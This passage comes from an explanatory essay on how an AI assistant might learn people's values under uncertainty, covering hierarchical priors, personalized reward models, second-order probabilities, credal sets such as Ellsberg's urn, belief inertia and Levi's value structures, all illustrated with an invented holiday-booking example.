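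$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{K}}\left(2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\ln K}\right)$$

where K is the number of sampled policies and γ the discount factor. With γ = 0.95 and 10,000 samples the limit is about 0.7, on values that can run up to 20. The designer still has to choose a measure over reward functions to divide the probability among those that fit, so an ordinary prior comes back in at this point.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the hierarchical model in small simulations. In a chain of a few states, they split ten demonstrations among one, two, five or ten tasks, and the model's advantage over plain imitation grew with the number of tasks. They then generated random worlds with up to about 20 tasks and one 50-step demonstration for each. A flat model, which assumed that all the demonstrators shared one reward function, could find better policies than the demonstrators' own, but its results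 slowly worsened as tasks were added. The hierarchical model did better still and improved with more tasks. This is expected, because the tasks were drawn from the kind of hierarchy that the model assumes. The experiments did not test whether people's values fit that assumption.

### Many users with different preferences

Chatbot developers face this problem on a larger scale. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. If a single reward function is fitted to both users, it scores the two answers about equally and satisfies neither.

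Several recent models therefore replace the single function with a distribution over users. *MiCRo* (2025) uses a fixed number of subpopulations, each with its own reward function. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) treats each person's reward parameters as draws from an unknown population distribution, which may be continuous, and infers those parameters from a few examples. *Co-Exploration and Co-Exploitation via Shared Structure in Multi-Task Bandits* (2025) updates an explicit hyperprior using the histories of all its users. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) gives each person a ranking, which may leave some pairs of items unordered, and pulls it towards a central ranking.

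How hard should a system pull? The classical answer, which Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies to reward models, is a weighted average of the person's own estimate and the population mean. The person's own estimate gets the weight

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

where τ² is the variance between people and V is the variance of the noise in the individual estimate. Suppose that Ben's few trips suggest that a trek is worth 9 to him, with a noise variance of 4, and that the company's customers average 5 with a variance of 1. Then ω = 0.2 and the estimate for Ben is 5.8. Over the whole population this cuts the expected squared error from 4 to 0.8. But if treks really are worth 9 to Ben, it raises his own expected squared error from 4 to 10.4. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives the condition for an individual. Moving all the way to the centre helps exactly when the person's squared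 distance from it is smaller than the noise variance, which in this example means a true value between 3 and 7. Pooling is a good bet for a randomly chosen customer and a bad one for an unusual customer, and the assistant usually cannot tell which it has.

Raj tested the formula on 1,394 participants in PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Some people bunch their scores together and others spread them out. Converting a reward model's output into scores with one formula for everyone gave a typical error of 25.52 points. Using a separate formula for each person reduced the error to 23.73, and pulling those formulas towards the average reduced it slightly further, to 23.33. Raj's method learned how people use the scale rather than what they want. Rescaling a person's scores keeps them in the same order, so it didn't change which of two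 answers the system expected that person to prefer.

Differences in what people want were harder to find. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's reward function into a population part and a personal part, and fits it to PRISM and a second dataset, Community Alignment. On Community Alignment, deleting every personal part changed the accuracy on new comparisons by less than a tenth of a percentage point, well within the noise. When the system adapted to a new user using five comparisons, it did slightly worse than if it had assumed that the user was average. The method does find personal preferences when they are present. After Eldagla and colleagues planted opposing preferences in the PRISM data, its accuracy rose from 0.54 to about 0.83. They add that real differences may be weaker than the planted ones,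 or take a form that their model cannot represent. A hierarchy fitted to these data would in any case have a small τ² and treat nearly everyone as average.

Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, found much larger benefits, though with students simulated by a language model. A system with six teaching styles tutored 350 students one after another, for 24 questions each, and had to work out which styles each student liked. They measured regret, the gap in utility between the answers shown and the best available, excluding the part that no system could avoid. A system that learned a prior from earlier students had 23–26% less of this regret than one that started afresh with each student.

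Two rival methods learned only what the average student was like and fixed the spread around that average in advance. They did worse than no pooling on one group of students and better on two others. In a simulated population whose members had nothing in common, pooling without a safeguard raised regret by 13%. The safeguard allowed pooling only while it predicted earlier students' choices better than individual learning did. The system also kept a broad component for students unlike any so far, with a probability of at least 20/(20 + *n*) after *n* students, which is still 10% after 180 students.

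All these methods need data from other users, which a new service doesn't have. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) instead asked a language model for a prior, in terms such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. They tested it on seven datasets of people's choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. One dataset records real trips in London, and the other six are surveys of hypothetical choices. For the London trips, before the system had seen any of a person's choices, the language model's prior predicted 62% of them correctly, against 22% for an uninformed prior and 78% for a hierarchical model fitted to about 1,200 other travellers. By a measure that also penalizes misplaced confidence, the language model's prior was as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 people. The language model's estimates of its own uncertainty were poor. On the dataset used for development,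 Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen its stated ranges about sixteenfold before the system could learn from them at a reasonable speed. So a language model can suggest where to centre a prior, but its stated uncertainty is not yet much use as a hyperprior.

### Do second-order probabilities mean anything?

The two offices pose no philosophical difficulty. The probability of 0.5 concerns an ordinary fact, which office Alice signed up at. An assistant could also give a weight of one-third to each of the flat priors over *w*, log *w* and 1/*w*, but it is hard to say what the one-third is a probability of, because these priors do not correspond to different offices where she might have signed up.

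The statistician Leonard Savage thought that second-order probabilities faced insurmountable difficulties. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he objected that an uncertain probability collapses into its average, which can be used in its place. Bruno de Finetti's view of probability suggests a more radical objection. If a probability statement expresses the speaker's attitude and describes nothing, it cannot be true or false, so a second probability has nothing to be about.

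The philosopher Brian Skyrms defended second-order probabilities in *Higher Order Degrees of Belief* (1980). He argued that a person's degrees of belief show up in how she is disposed to bet and act, and that these dispositions are facts about her, which she can be unsure of just as she can be unsure of her blood pressure. This answers de Finetti, but it is less useful for the assistant, which can usually look up its own probabilities but still has to work out which ones it ought to have.

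In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987), the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave an answer that suits the assistant better. He argued that ordinary probability models already contain the distinction that people hope to draw with a second level. On this view, a probability is shaky if learning certain further facts would change it a lot, and the model already specifies by how much. The assistant's 0.5 for Alice is shaky because learning her office would change it to 0.3 or 0.7. The same 0.5 would be firmer if the company had one office with an even mix of customers. Savage's objection is therefore weaker than it seems. The average is enough to decide what to do now, but not to determine what to believe about Ben or how valuable it would be to look at the files.

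By Pearl's test, the weight of one-third on each flat prior is meaningful only if some discovery could favour one of them. A survey of how other people trade adventure against rest might provide such evidence. If no such evidence could exist, the weights only serve to choose an average prior. Anyone who objects to a precise prior in that case has the same reason to object to precise weights. Some philosophers would drop the weights and keep the set of priors.

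### Why stop at two levels?

Savage's other objection was that nothing stops the hierarchy. If the assistant is unsure of its prior, it is presumably unsure of its hyperprior too. Someone has to choose which priors to include and how to weight them, and adding another level only moves that choice to the new level. The three flat priors, weighted equally, give H1 a probability of 0.5. If the designer had not thought of 1/*w* and had weighted the other two equally, the probability would have been 0.70.

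I. J. Good, a statistician who was working with such hierarchies in the early 1950s, worried less about this. He accepted that probabilities become vaguer at each level up but thought that the vagueness also matters less. Suppose, for example, that the assistant is unsure whether the northern office should have a weight of 0.4 or 0.6. Alice's probability of being adventurous then lies between 0.46 and 0.54, because any change in the weight is multiplied by the difference between the offices, 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Once the assistant takes her magazine into account, the range is 0.77 to 0.82. It books the trek anywhere in that range, so further levels could be left out without loss.

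This is less reassuring the further apart the candidate priors are. For the flat priors over *w* and 1/*w*, the multiplier is 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82, so most of the doubt about the weights remains. Evidence can compensate for this when the choice is between H1 and H2. Alice's magazines cannot do so when the choice is between H1 and H3, so the booking depends on the top-level prior the designer chose. Adding levels does not help, because a distribution over hyperpriors averages to a single hyperprior, which in turn averages to a single prior.

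Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, wants a system that can learn at every level, with no fixed top level. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* starts from the familiar point that nobody can write down a perfect objective for an AI. The usual remedy is to learn the objective from people, but nobody can write down a perfect way of learning it either, so the system should be able to learn that too, and so on upwards. People can comment explicitly on only a few levels, so what the system learns at one level must carry over to the others, as a preference for simple hypotheses might.

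Demski also wants people to be able to correct both how the system thinks and what it concludes. Adding second-level hypotheses to assess which first-level hypotheses are trustworthy is not enough, because nobody is checking the second level, which may be just as bad. Every part of the system that can change its behaviour should be open to correction.

*Recursive Quantilizers II* is Demski's attempt at such a design. A quantilizer is a cautious optimizer that takes a distribution of options that are mostly safe, ranks them with a scoring rule and picks at random from the top fraction, *q*. In Demski's scheme, the options are question-answering systems. People supply the first distribution and scoring rule, and the systems selected in each round propose both for the next, until another round would change nothing. The regress then ends at a point where the levels are consistent with one another,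 so the design doesn't need a final level.

Demski doubts that the scheme would work. If an option drawn from the safe distribution is catastrophic with probability *c*, the option a single quantilizer chooses is catastrophic with probability at most *c*/*q*. With *c* at 0.1% and *q* at 10%, this limit is 1% after one round, 10% after two, and 100% after three, which guarantees nothing. The scheme is safe only if its ability to recognize catastrophes improves faster than the risk accumulates over the rounds, and Demski has no proof that this would happen.

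Others have questioned the aim. One objection is that people are bad at giving abstract advice because they overlook things that would be obvious in a concrete case. If so, the upper levels would learn from poor data. Another is that the system may not need to learn everything, and that a tolerable notion of being helpful, with some allowance for error in the feedback, might be enough. A commenter on *Four Motivations* thought the technical problem was manageable, and suggested that the system keep a log of its thoughts, with a component that reads the log and modifies the system, including itself. Demski replied that the difficulty is circularity. Each hypothesis would include claims about how to judge hypotheses, including itself, so an observation would change the probabilities of some hypotheses directly, which would then change the probabilities of others that depend on them. This seems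 to conflict with Bayes' theorem, and nobody has worked out what should replace it.

A stable end point might not be good. Demski expects that many value systems are as consistent as ours and would rate just as highly by their own standards. The one the process settles on therefore depends on the distribution and scoring rule that people supply at the start.

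## Using a set of priors instead of one

A hyperprior needs weights, and sometimes there is no reason to prefer one choice of weights over another. The assistant can then keep the candidate priors without weighting them. They form a credal set, which is an unweighted set of probability distributions that together represent a state of belief. Levi also requires the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it.

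With only two value hypotheses, a convex set is an interval of probabilities for H1. Imagine that Alice is one of the first customers of a new company with no records, and that the assistant's credal set contains every prior from 0.3 to 0.7. (The numbers for Alice and the other customers are again invented.) Each prior gives the trek a different expected utility, from 3 to 7. The lower expectation of an action is the smallest expected utility it has across the set C, and the upper expectation is the largest:

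$$\underline{E}(a) = \min_{P \in C} \sum_R P(R)\,R(a), \qquad \overline{E}(a) = \max_{P \in C} \sum_R P(R)\,R(a)$$

The beach also ranges from 3 to 7, while the city break is worth exactly 4 and the voucher exactly 2. These ranges don't show that the values of the trek and the beach add up to 10 under every prior in the set, so tossing a fair coin to choose between them is always worth 5. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) treats the whole set as the belief and the ranges only as summaries of it.

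The statistician Peter Walley arrived at the same quantities through betting. De Finetti had assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price would sell it at that price, so each person has one fair price for every bet. Walley dropped this assumption. In his theory, the lower expectation is the highest price at which someone will buy a bet, and the upper expectation is the lowest price at which they will sell it. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if Alice is adventurous. The assistant will buy it for anything below 0.30, sell it for anything above 0.70, and do neither between those prices. A theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* connects the two approaches by showing that a person's buying prices are consistent with one another exactly when they are the lower expectations of some set of probability distributions. Different sets can produce the same prices. For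 example, a set containing only 0.3 and 0.7 gives the same prices as the whole interval between them.

### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known argument for using a set of priors comes from a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You choose between a bet that pays $100 if a randomly drawn ball is red and one that pays $100 if it is black. In a second choice, one bet pays $100 if the ball is red or yellow, and the other pays $100 if it is black or yellow. Many people choose red the first time and black or yellow the second time.

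No single probability distribution makes both choices best. Choosing a bet on red over a bet on black requires red to be more probable, but choosing a bet on black or yellow over a bet on red or yellow requires black to be more probable, because yellow pays in both bets. A credal set can represent what people know about the urn, with a probability of 1/3 for red, anything from 0 to 2/3 for black, and the remainder for yellow.

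| Bet that pays $100 | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $33 | $33 |
| Black | $0 | $67 |
| Red or yellow | $33 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $67 | $67 |

Both times, people choose the bet whose expected value they know. Levi's account permits this because each bet in a pair has the highest expected value under some distribution in the set. Expected value therefore doesn't settle the choice, and people may choose by worst case instead. A hyperprior would not justify both choices, because averaging over the possible mixtures, whatever their weights, gives a single probability for black. No single probability makes both choices maximize expected value.

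Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest another explanation, that people suspect a trick because whoever offers a bet on black may know how many balls are black. A model with a single prior can include that suspicion. Some experiments also found the pattern less often than its fame would suggest. The urn is good evidence that a single prior can't represent a certain kind of caution, but weaker evidence that the caution is rational.

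The same problem can arise with values. Of the 90 customers going on a coach tour, 30 have told the company that they want museums. The other 60 want either climbing or spas, but nobody recorded how many want which. An assistant has a free pass to send to one customer drawn at random. If the choice is between a museum pass and a climbing pass, a cautious designer might want it to send the museum pass, which has exactly a 1/3 chance of pleasing the customer. If the choice is between a pass for museums and spas and a pass for climbing and spas, the same designer might want it to send the second, which has exactly a 2/3 chance. An assistant that maximizes expected utility under a single prior can't strictly prefer both the museum pass in the first case and the climbing and spa pass in the second.

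### Thin evidence and conflicting sources

The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes the balance of evidence from its weight. If a coin has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, 0.5 is a well-supported probability for heads. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed, 0.5 only avoids favoring heads or tails. A single prior gives both coins the same probability. Defenders of single priors reply, much as Pearl did about shaky probabilities, that a few tosses would change the probability for the bent coin but barely change it for the tested one. That is true, and it accounts for how people learn, but it doesn't justify preferring to bet on the tested coin when there will be only one bet, a preference many people find sensible.

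Sometimes there is no natural neutral prior. In an example of Adam Elga's, a stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. There is no obvious probability to assign to toothpaste coming out next. Alice faces the same difficulty in choosing between flat priors over *w*, log *w* and 1/*w*. A credal set containing all three priors treats *w* and 1/*w* alike, but it gives a wide interval, from 0.09 to 0.91.

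A set of priors can also come from conflicting sources. Suppose a travel survey gives a probability of 0.3 that a customer like Alice is adventurous, a language model gives 0.7, and there is no basis for trusting one over the other. Averaging them gives 0.5, which matches neither source, and can also remove a property the sources share. If each source treats Alice's and Ben's wants as independent, the probability that both customers are adventurous is 0.09 under the survey and 0.49 under the language model. The average is 0.29, but independence would require 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. After averaging, the assistant treats Alice's wants as evidence about Ben's, although the two are independent under both sources.

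A Bayesian can answer that this is correct, because an adventurous Alice would be a reason to trust the language model more. I think this answer works when one of the sources is right about a fact common to both customers. It is less convincing when the sources disagree because they mean different things by "adventurous". A set meant to preserve the sources' agreement must also exclude the averages, which conflicts with Levi's requirement that the set be convex. A wide interval can result from little evidence, but also from two large, careful surveys that contradict each other.

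### Three ways to build the set

A designer who already has a base prior can contaminate it. The set then contains every mixture of the base prior P₀ with some other distribution Q, where Q can be anything and ε fixes its share:

$$C = \{(1-\varepsilon)\,P_0 + \varepsilon\,Q\}$$

With a base prior of 0.5 and ε = 0.4, the probability of H1 is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4*q*, where *q* is the probability that Q gives to H1. As *q* goes from 0 to 1, the total goes from 0.3 to 0.7. This set of priors suits a designer who has a reason for the base prior, such as a survey, but thinks there is a 40% chance that the survey doesn't apply to Alice and has no idea what to believe if it doesn't. The lower expectation is 1 − ε times the expected utility under the base prior, plus ε times the worst possible utility. For the trek this is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and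 Muandet, 2025) places contamination in a family of models for which the lower probabilities of events are enough to calculate every lower expectation exactly. For credal sets outside this family, the same calculation gives only a bound.

Another way is to ask for bounds, since people can rule out some values without being able to choose among the rest. A travel agent may be unable to name the share of adventurous customers but willing to rule out anything below 0.3 or above 0.7. Walley's theory, which Miranda explains in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, gives two tests for such bounds. The first is whether they lead to a sure loss. Suppose each customer wants either adventure or rest. An agent who gives adventure a probability of at least 0.6 and rest at least 0.5 would pay 1.10 for two tickets that together pay exactly 1. The second test is whether the bounds are consistent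 with each other's consequences. An agent who gives each option at least 0.3, but thinks adventure could be as high as 0.8, avoids a sure loss but has set the upper bound too high, because adventure can be at most 0.7 if rest is at least 0.3. The assistant can correct that bound without asking again. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) applies a similar method to the people who label training data. Their imprecise labels limit the probabilities for each example, and the credal set contains every distribution within those limits, so a predictor has a range of expected errors instead of one.

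Developers can also train several models and put each one's prediction into the set. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) does this with several small add-ons to one language model, whose predictions give each candidate answer a lower and an upper probability. The counterpart in value learning is an ensemble of reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) traces errors in reward models to limited data and to randomness in training. The reason for keeping all the models is that when several fit the data about equally well but disagree about a new case, the data don't settle that case. This is the weakest of the three justifications, because the width of the set depends on how many models the developers train and how much they vary the training, and models with the same flaw will agree with one another and still be wrong.

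Some work on ensembles favors probabilities or weights over an unweighted set. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for replacing a reward model's single score with one probability distribution over scores. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) weights the reward functions in an ensemble to match how people's preferences are split. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer, reward functions with about 70% of the weight should prefer it too. An ensemble built from *k* randomly chosen annotators has an expected squared error of at most 1/(4*k*) in this share, so with 25 annotators the typical error is at most 0.1. These weights describe a population, so leaving them out would discard information about how common each preference is.

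### Updating each prior

The standard way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' theorem to each member separately and collect the results. When Alice buys the climbing magazine, a prior of *p* becomes

$$\frac{0.8p}{0.8p + 0.2(1-p)} = \frac{4p}{1+3p}$$

The posterior increases with *p*, so only the two ends of the range need calculating. A prior of 0.3 gives a posterior of 0.632, and a prior of 0.7 gives 0.903.

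| Option | Before the magazine | After the magazine |
|---|---|---|
| Trek | 3 to 7 | 6.3 to 9.0 |
| Beach | 3 to 7 | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| City break | 4 | 4 |
| Voucher | 2 | 2 |

Before the assistant saw the climbing magazine, the best holiday depended on which prior it used. Now the trek is best under every prior, so the assistant can book it without choosing between them. A second climbing magazine would narrow the interval to between 0.873 and 0.974.

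Evidence that cannot distinguish between two hypotheses does not reduce the uncertainty between them. Suppose H3, under which Alice likes reading about mountains but wants to lie on a beach, is included again. If the base prior gives 0.25 to H1, 0.5 to H2 and 0.25 to H3, again with 40% contamination, the probability of H1 starts between 0.15 and 0.55. After ten climbing magazines, the interval widens to between 0.21 and 0.79, because H2 has been ruled out and the split between H1 and H3 still depends on the prior. More magazines will not narrow it. An assistant with only the base prior would give H1 a probability of 0.5 at this point, with no indication of how much that number depended on the prior.

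There are other ways to update a set, and *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) found that they often lead to incompatible conclusions. Updating each member separately ensures that every member obeys Bayes' theorem, but it permits dilation, in which an interval widens whatever the evidence turns out to be.

### Why total ignorance never ends

It is tempting to start a value learning system with every prior from 0 to 1, so that nobody's opinion about human values gets in. Such a system would never learn anything. A prior of exactly 0 stays at 0 and a prior of exactly 1 stays at 1. Leaving out those two doesn't help. For any probability *r* strictly between 0 and 1, the prior

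$$p = \frac{r}{r + 4^n(1-r)}$$

arrives at exactly *r* after *n* climbing magazines. After ten of them, a prior of about one in a million has risen to 0.5, and smaller priors are still below it. The interval therefore still runs from 0 to 1, and the trek is still worth anything from 0 to 10. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley was untroubled by it and regarded total ignorance as a trivial state from which nobody should expect useful conclusions. A set that stops just short of it can do much better. With priors from 0.001 to 0.999, five climbing magazines raise the lower end to 0.506, at which point every prior favours the trek.

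That remedy works because Alice has one settled preference and the assistant knows how strongly each purchase bears on it. Learning what share of customers are adventurous is harder. For such problems, Walley proposed a set of priors called the imprecise Dirichlet model. With two kinds of customer, the set can contain every Beta(a, b) hyperprior with a + b = 2. The probability that the first customer is adventurous can then be anywhere between 0 and 1, but the model still allows learning. If the company finds out that nine of ten customers wanted adventure, the probability that the next one will lies between 9/12 and 11/12.

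The company has to learn what customers *wanted*, but it sees only imperfect signs of this, as a doctor sees a test result instead of the disease. In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) proved that if every sign has nonzero probability under every hypothesis, the interval stays at 0 to 1 however much data arrives. The set contains hyperpriors that put almost all their probability on hardly anyone being adventurous. A single customer known to be adventurous contradicts the extreme view that nobody is, but a customer buying a climbing magazine doesn't, because tired customers sometimes buy one too. The result is the same whether they do so one time in five or one time in a million, although with a single prior an error rate of one in a million would hardly matter.

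Piatti and colleagues do not discuss values, but a value learning system is in this position because it sees noisy choices and never the wants behind them. Their result already assumes that the system knows exactly how noisy the choices are, so better knowledge of human error wouldn't help.

Cutting off the extremes may not be enough either. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, considers the set of all hyperpriors that give every range of shares some probability and whose first prediction lies within certain limits, say 0.3 and 0.7. Whatever the data, every value between those limits remains a possible prediction, because some hyperpriors in the set barely respond to data. For example, Beta(4000, 6000) starts at 0.40 and reaches only 0.405 after 90 out of 100 customers are adventurous. Learning is possible again if the set also excludes such hyperpriors. If a and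 b are both between 1 and 10, the first prediction lies between 0.09 and 0.91, and after the same hundred customers the next lies between 0.82 and 0.90.

This is a problem for anyone who wanted a credal set in order to avoid going beyond the evidence, since no evidence excluded the stubborn hyperpriors. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma, in which the believer either fails to learn from evidence or escapes by means that seem to conflict with the original motive. Joyce accepts the failure to learn, arguing that someone who really knows nothing also doesn't know what the data would support. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, tries to avoid the dilemma by constraining the set as a whole, and Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of sets avoids the problem. Vallinder concludes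 that the choice of set has to be largely subjective. I think this is right for value learning, where somebody has to exclude some priors before the first observation.

Designers may not have to exclude many priors from the set. No behaviour can change the odds between the correct account of Alice and its mirror image, in which her wants are reversed. A designer with a single prior has to choose an exact probability for the mirror image, whereas one with a credal set only has to keep the upper bound on that probability below one-half. Every prior in the set then ranks Alice's options correctly. Setting this bound is still a normative assumption, but a much weaker one than choosing an exact probability.

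### The same priors with and without weights

The ends of the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 are the priors for the southern and northern offices, so a credal set can be compared directly with a hyperprior. In the table, the hyperprior starts with equal weights on the two offices, and the credal set contains every possible weighting of them. In the last row, a hundred customers from the same office have each bought one magazine, 62 about climbing and 38 about spas.

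| Probability of being adventurous | Hyperprior | Credal set |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, before her magazine | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Alice, after it | 0.8 | 0.632 to 0.903 |
| Ben, after Alice's magazine | 0.548 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Next customer, after a hundred others | 0.70 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

Alice's purchase shifts the hyperprior's weights towards the northern office. The credal set has no weights to shift, so an assistant using it can still learn about Alice, but it starts in total ignorance about the office and stays that way. After the hundred customers, an assistant with the hyperprior is practically certain that the office is the northern one, while an assistant with the credal set has learned nothing about the next customer.

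One fix is to discard any prior under which the evidence was much less probable than under the best prior in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions proposals of this kind and adds that they need more work. If the assistant discards priors under which the evidence was less than a tenth as probable as under the best one, it can learn about Alice even when the set runs from 0 to 1. The interval narrows to 0.4 to 1 after two climbing magazines, and to 0.99 to 1 after five. But somebody has to choose the one-tenth threshold, and discarding priors that predict badly brings back a crude form of the weights.

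The hyperprior is therefore plainly better for the two offices. The credal set is more attractive for the flat priors over *w* and 1/*w*, because no such fact supports any particular weights for them.

### Objections

The comparison leads to a general objection to sets of priors, which is that an assistant with the same doubts can act differently depending on how it represents them. For example, it may be unsure which office Alice used and what she wants. It can represent each doubt with probabilities within every prior in the set, or by including several priors that differ on it.

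| Doubts expressed by the set | Priors for H1 | Trek before the magazine | Trek after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 5 | 8 |
| Which office | 0.3 to 0.7 | 3 to 7 | 6.3 to 9.0 |
| Which office, and what Alice wants | 0 to 1 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

The city break is always worth 4. Before the magazine, an assistant that goes by lower expectations prefers the trek to the city break only in the first row. After the magazine, it prefers the trek in the first two rows, but it will never prefer it in the third. Designers can settle the clear cases by putting a doubt inside the members of the set when evidence supports a probability for it, and in the set itself when nothing does. If the company's records show that half its customers use each office, for example, the assistant should use those records. But evidence can support a probability to different degrees, as with a mediocre survey,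 so two careful designers could divide the doubt differently and build assistants that book different holidays.

Critics also object that the edges of a set are as arbitrary as a single prior. They ask what justifies a lower edge of 0.3 over 0.29 if nothing justifies a prior of 0.5 over 0.49. The designer could represent uncertainty about the edges with a set of sets, but its edges would raise the same question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a model only needs as much detail as its purpose requires. For example, someone calculating the path of a cannonball can ignore the moon, but someone calculating the tides has to include it.

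In Alice's case, the designer can check how much the edge matters. After her magazine, the trek is best under every prior above 0.2, so moving the lower edge from 0.3 to 0.29 changes nothing, and the designer only has to defend the claim that the prior probability of H1 was at least 0.2. Before the magazine, the edge can matter a lot. An assistant that goes by lower expectations prefers the city break to the trek if the lower edge is 0.39, but has the opposite preference if it is 0.41. So the objection is correct that a set has a sharp boundary somewhere. A set still has an advantage over a single prior, because a designer can often defend a bound without being able to defend an exact value, and can see when the verdict depends on where the bound lies.

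The last objection is that the assistant can always be made to name a price at which it would take either side of a bet on H1, and that this price is its probability. The philosopher Mark Kaplan replied that being forced to name 0.8 doesn't give anyone a reason for 0.8, and called the demand "false precision". An assistant with no single price also behaves differently from one that has a single price. With a single prior of 0.5, the assistant would be indifferent between the trek and the beach week, so adding a free massage worth 0.5 to the beach week would make it choose the beach. With priors from 0.3 to 0.7, the beach week with the massage is worth between 3.5 and 7.5, and some priors still favour the trek.

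Elga argues this point with bets offered one after the other, like the two tickets at 0.45 that together pay exactly 1. An assistant with a credal set may refuse both and miss a certain profit of 0.10. In 2010 Elga argued that no acceptable decision rule for sets could forbid refusing both, and concluded that rational belief must be sharp. Others found a rule that does forbid it, and Elga later acknowledged this. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend rules that allow both refusals and argue that the rule forbidding them leads to odd choices in other cases.

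## When the values themselves are unsettled

Up to this point Alice has wanted either adventure or rest, and only the assistant has been in doubt. Now suppose that she wants both, and has no settled view of how much of one is worth giving up for the other. The original table of utilities still applies, but both columns describe her: the trek is worth 10 by her taste for adventure and 0 by her wish for rest, the beach is the reverse, and the city break is worth 4 and the voucher 2 by either standard. (All the calculations about Alice in this section are again invented.)

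Unsettled values change what counts as a mistake. If Alice definitely wants rest and the assistant books the trek, it has misjudged what she wants. If her values are unsettled, the trek is best by one of her own standards and worst by the other, and nothing the assistant could discover would show that the beach was the right choice. Asking her is less useful too, since she may make up an answer on the spot.

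To an observer, missing data about a person's preferences looks the same as preferences that are themselves unsettled. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, give the example of a company that has seen only a few of a customer's choices and so lacks the data to rank many pairs of products for her. But she may be unable to rank some pairs herself, for instance because she knows some outcomes well and others hardly at all. Jansen and colleagues represent both cases by the set of all utility functions that fit the known comparisons. This is convenient for calculation, but the set alone doesn't show whether more observation would shrink it.

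### Several permissible utility functions

Levi's *Value Structures*, a chapter of *Hard Choices* (1986), starts from value commitments, such as moral principles, professional duties, political loyalties, economic interests and personal projects. Each commitment limits how a person may rank her options, but rarely leaves only one possible ranking. In Levi's example, Jones has borrowed money from Smith and can repay in cash, by cheque or not at all. Jones's commitment to paying debts ranks both forms of repayment above not repaying. It leaves open how cash ranks against a cheque, which is different from ranking them equally.

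A person's commitments together leave a set of permissible ways to evaluate her options, which Levi calls her value structure. In *Choice and Foreknowledge*, another chapter of the same book, Levi calls an option V-admissible if at least one permissible evaluation ranks it best, and holds that a rational person chooses among the V-admissible options. E-admissibility, a rule for credal sets, applies the same idea to expected utility. For Alice, the trek and the beach are V-admissible, but the voucher isn't because the city break beats it by both standards.

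The city break is a harder case, because the answer can depend on whether compromises between her two standards are also permissible. Levi (2006) argues in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* that if two utility functions are permissible, so is every weighted average of them. With a weight of *w* on adventure, the trek is worth 10*w* and the beach 10(1 − *w*). One of the two is always worth at least 5, so a city break worth 4 is never best. But if the assistant can add theatre tickets that make the city break worth 6 by both standards, the city break is best for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6, and so becomes admissible.

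In Levi's terms, the plain city break is "second worst" because it is closer to the worst option than to the best by both standards, while the one with theatre tickets is second best. If only Alice's two original standards counted, neither city break would be admissible. Levi finds it attractive that a middling option should be permitted when it is second best and forbidden when it is second worst. The argument from open-mindedness supports the same view, since anyone who excludes the compromises between her standards has ruled out more ways of weighing things than Alice has. The distinction requires utilities that measure how much better one option is than another, because a ranking alone would put both city breaks in the middle.

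Levi also denies that a permissible utility function is true or false. It expresses an attitude, so Alice can't sensibly assign a probability of 0.6 to the adventure function being the right one. If she did, the weights would average her utility functions into one, as a hyperprior does with priors, and she would no longer be undecided. But a claim *about* her attitudes is true or false, so the assistant can be unsure which set of utility functions Alice has and can assign probabilities to the candidate sets.

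### When beliefs are unsettled too

Most choices depend on beliefs as well as values. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, lists four ways to represent a person who can't rank all her options:

| What varies | Which combinations count |
|---|---|
| Probabilities only | Every distribution with the one utility function |
| Utilities only | The one distribution with every utility function |
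| Both, separately | Every distribution with every utility function |
| Both, in pairs | Only certain distributions with certain utility functions |

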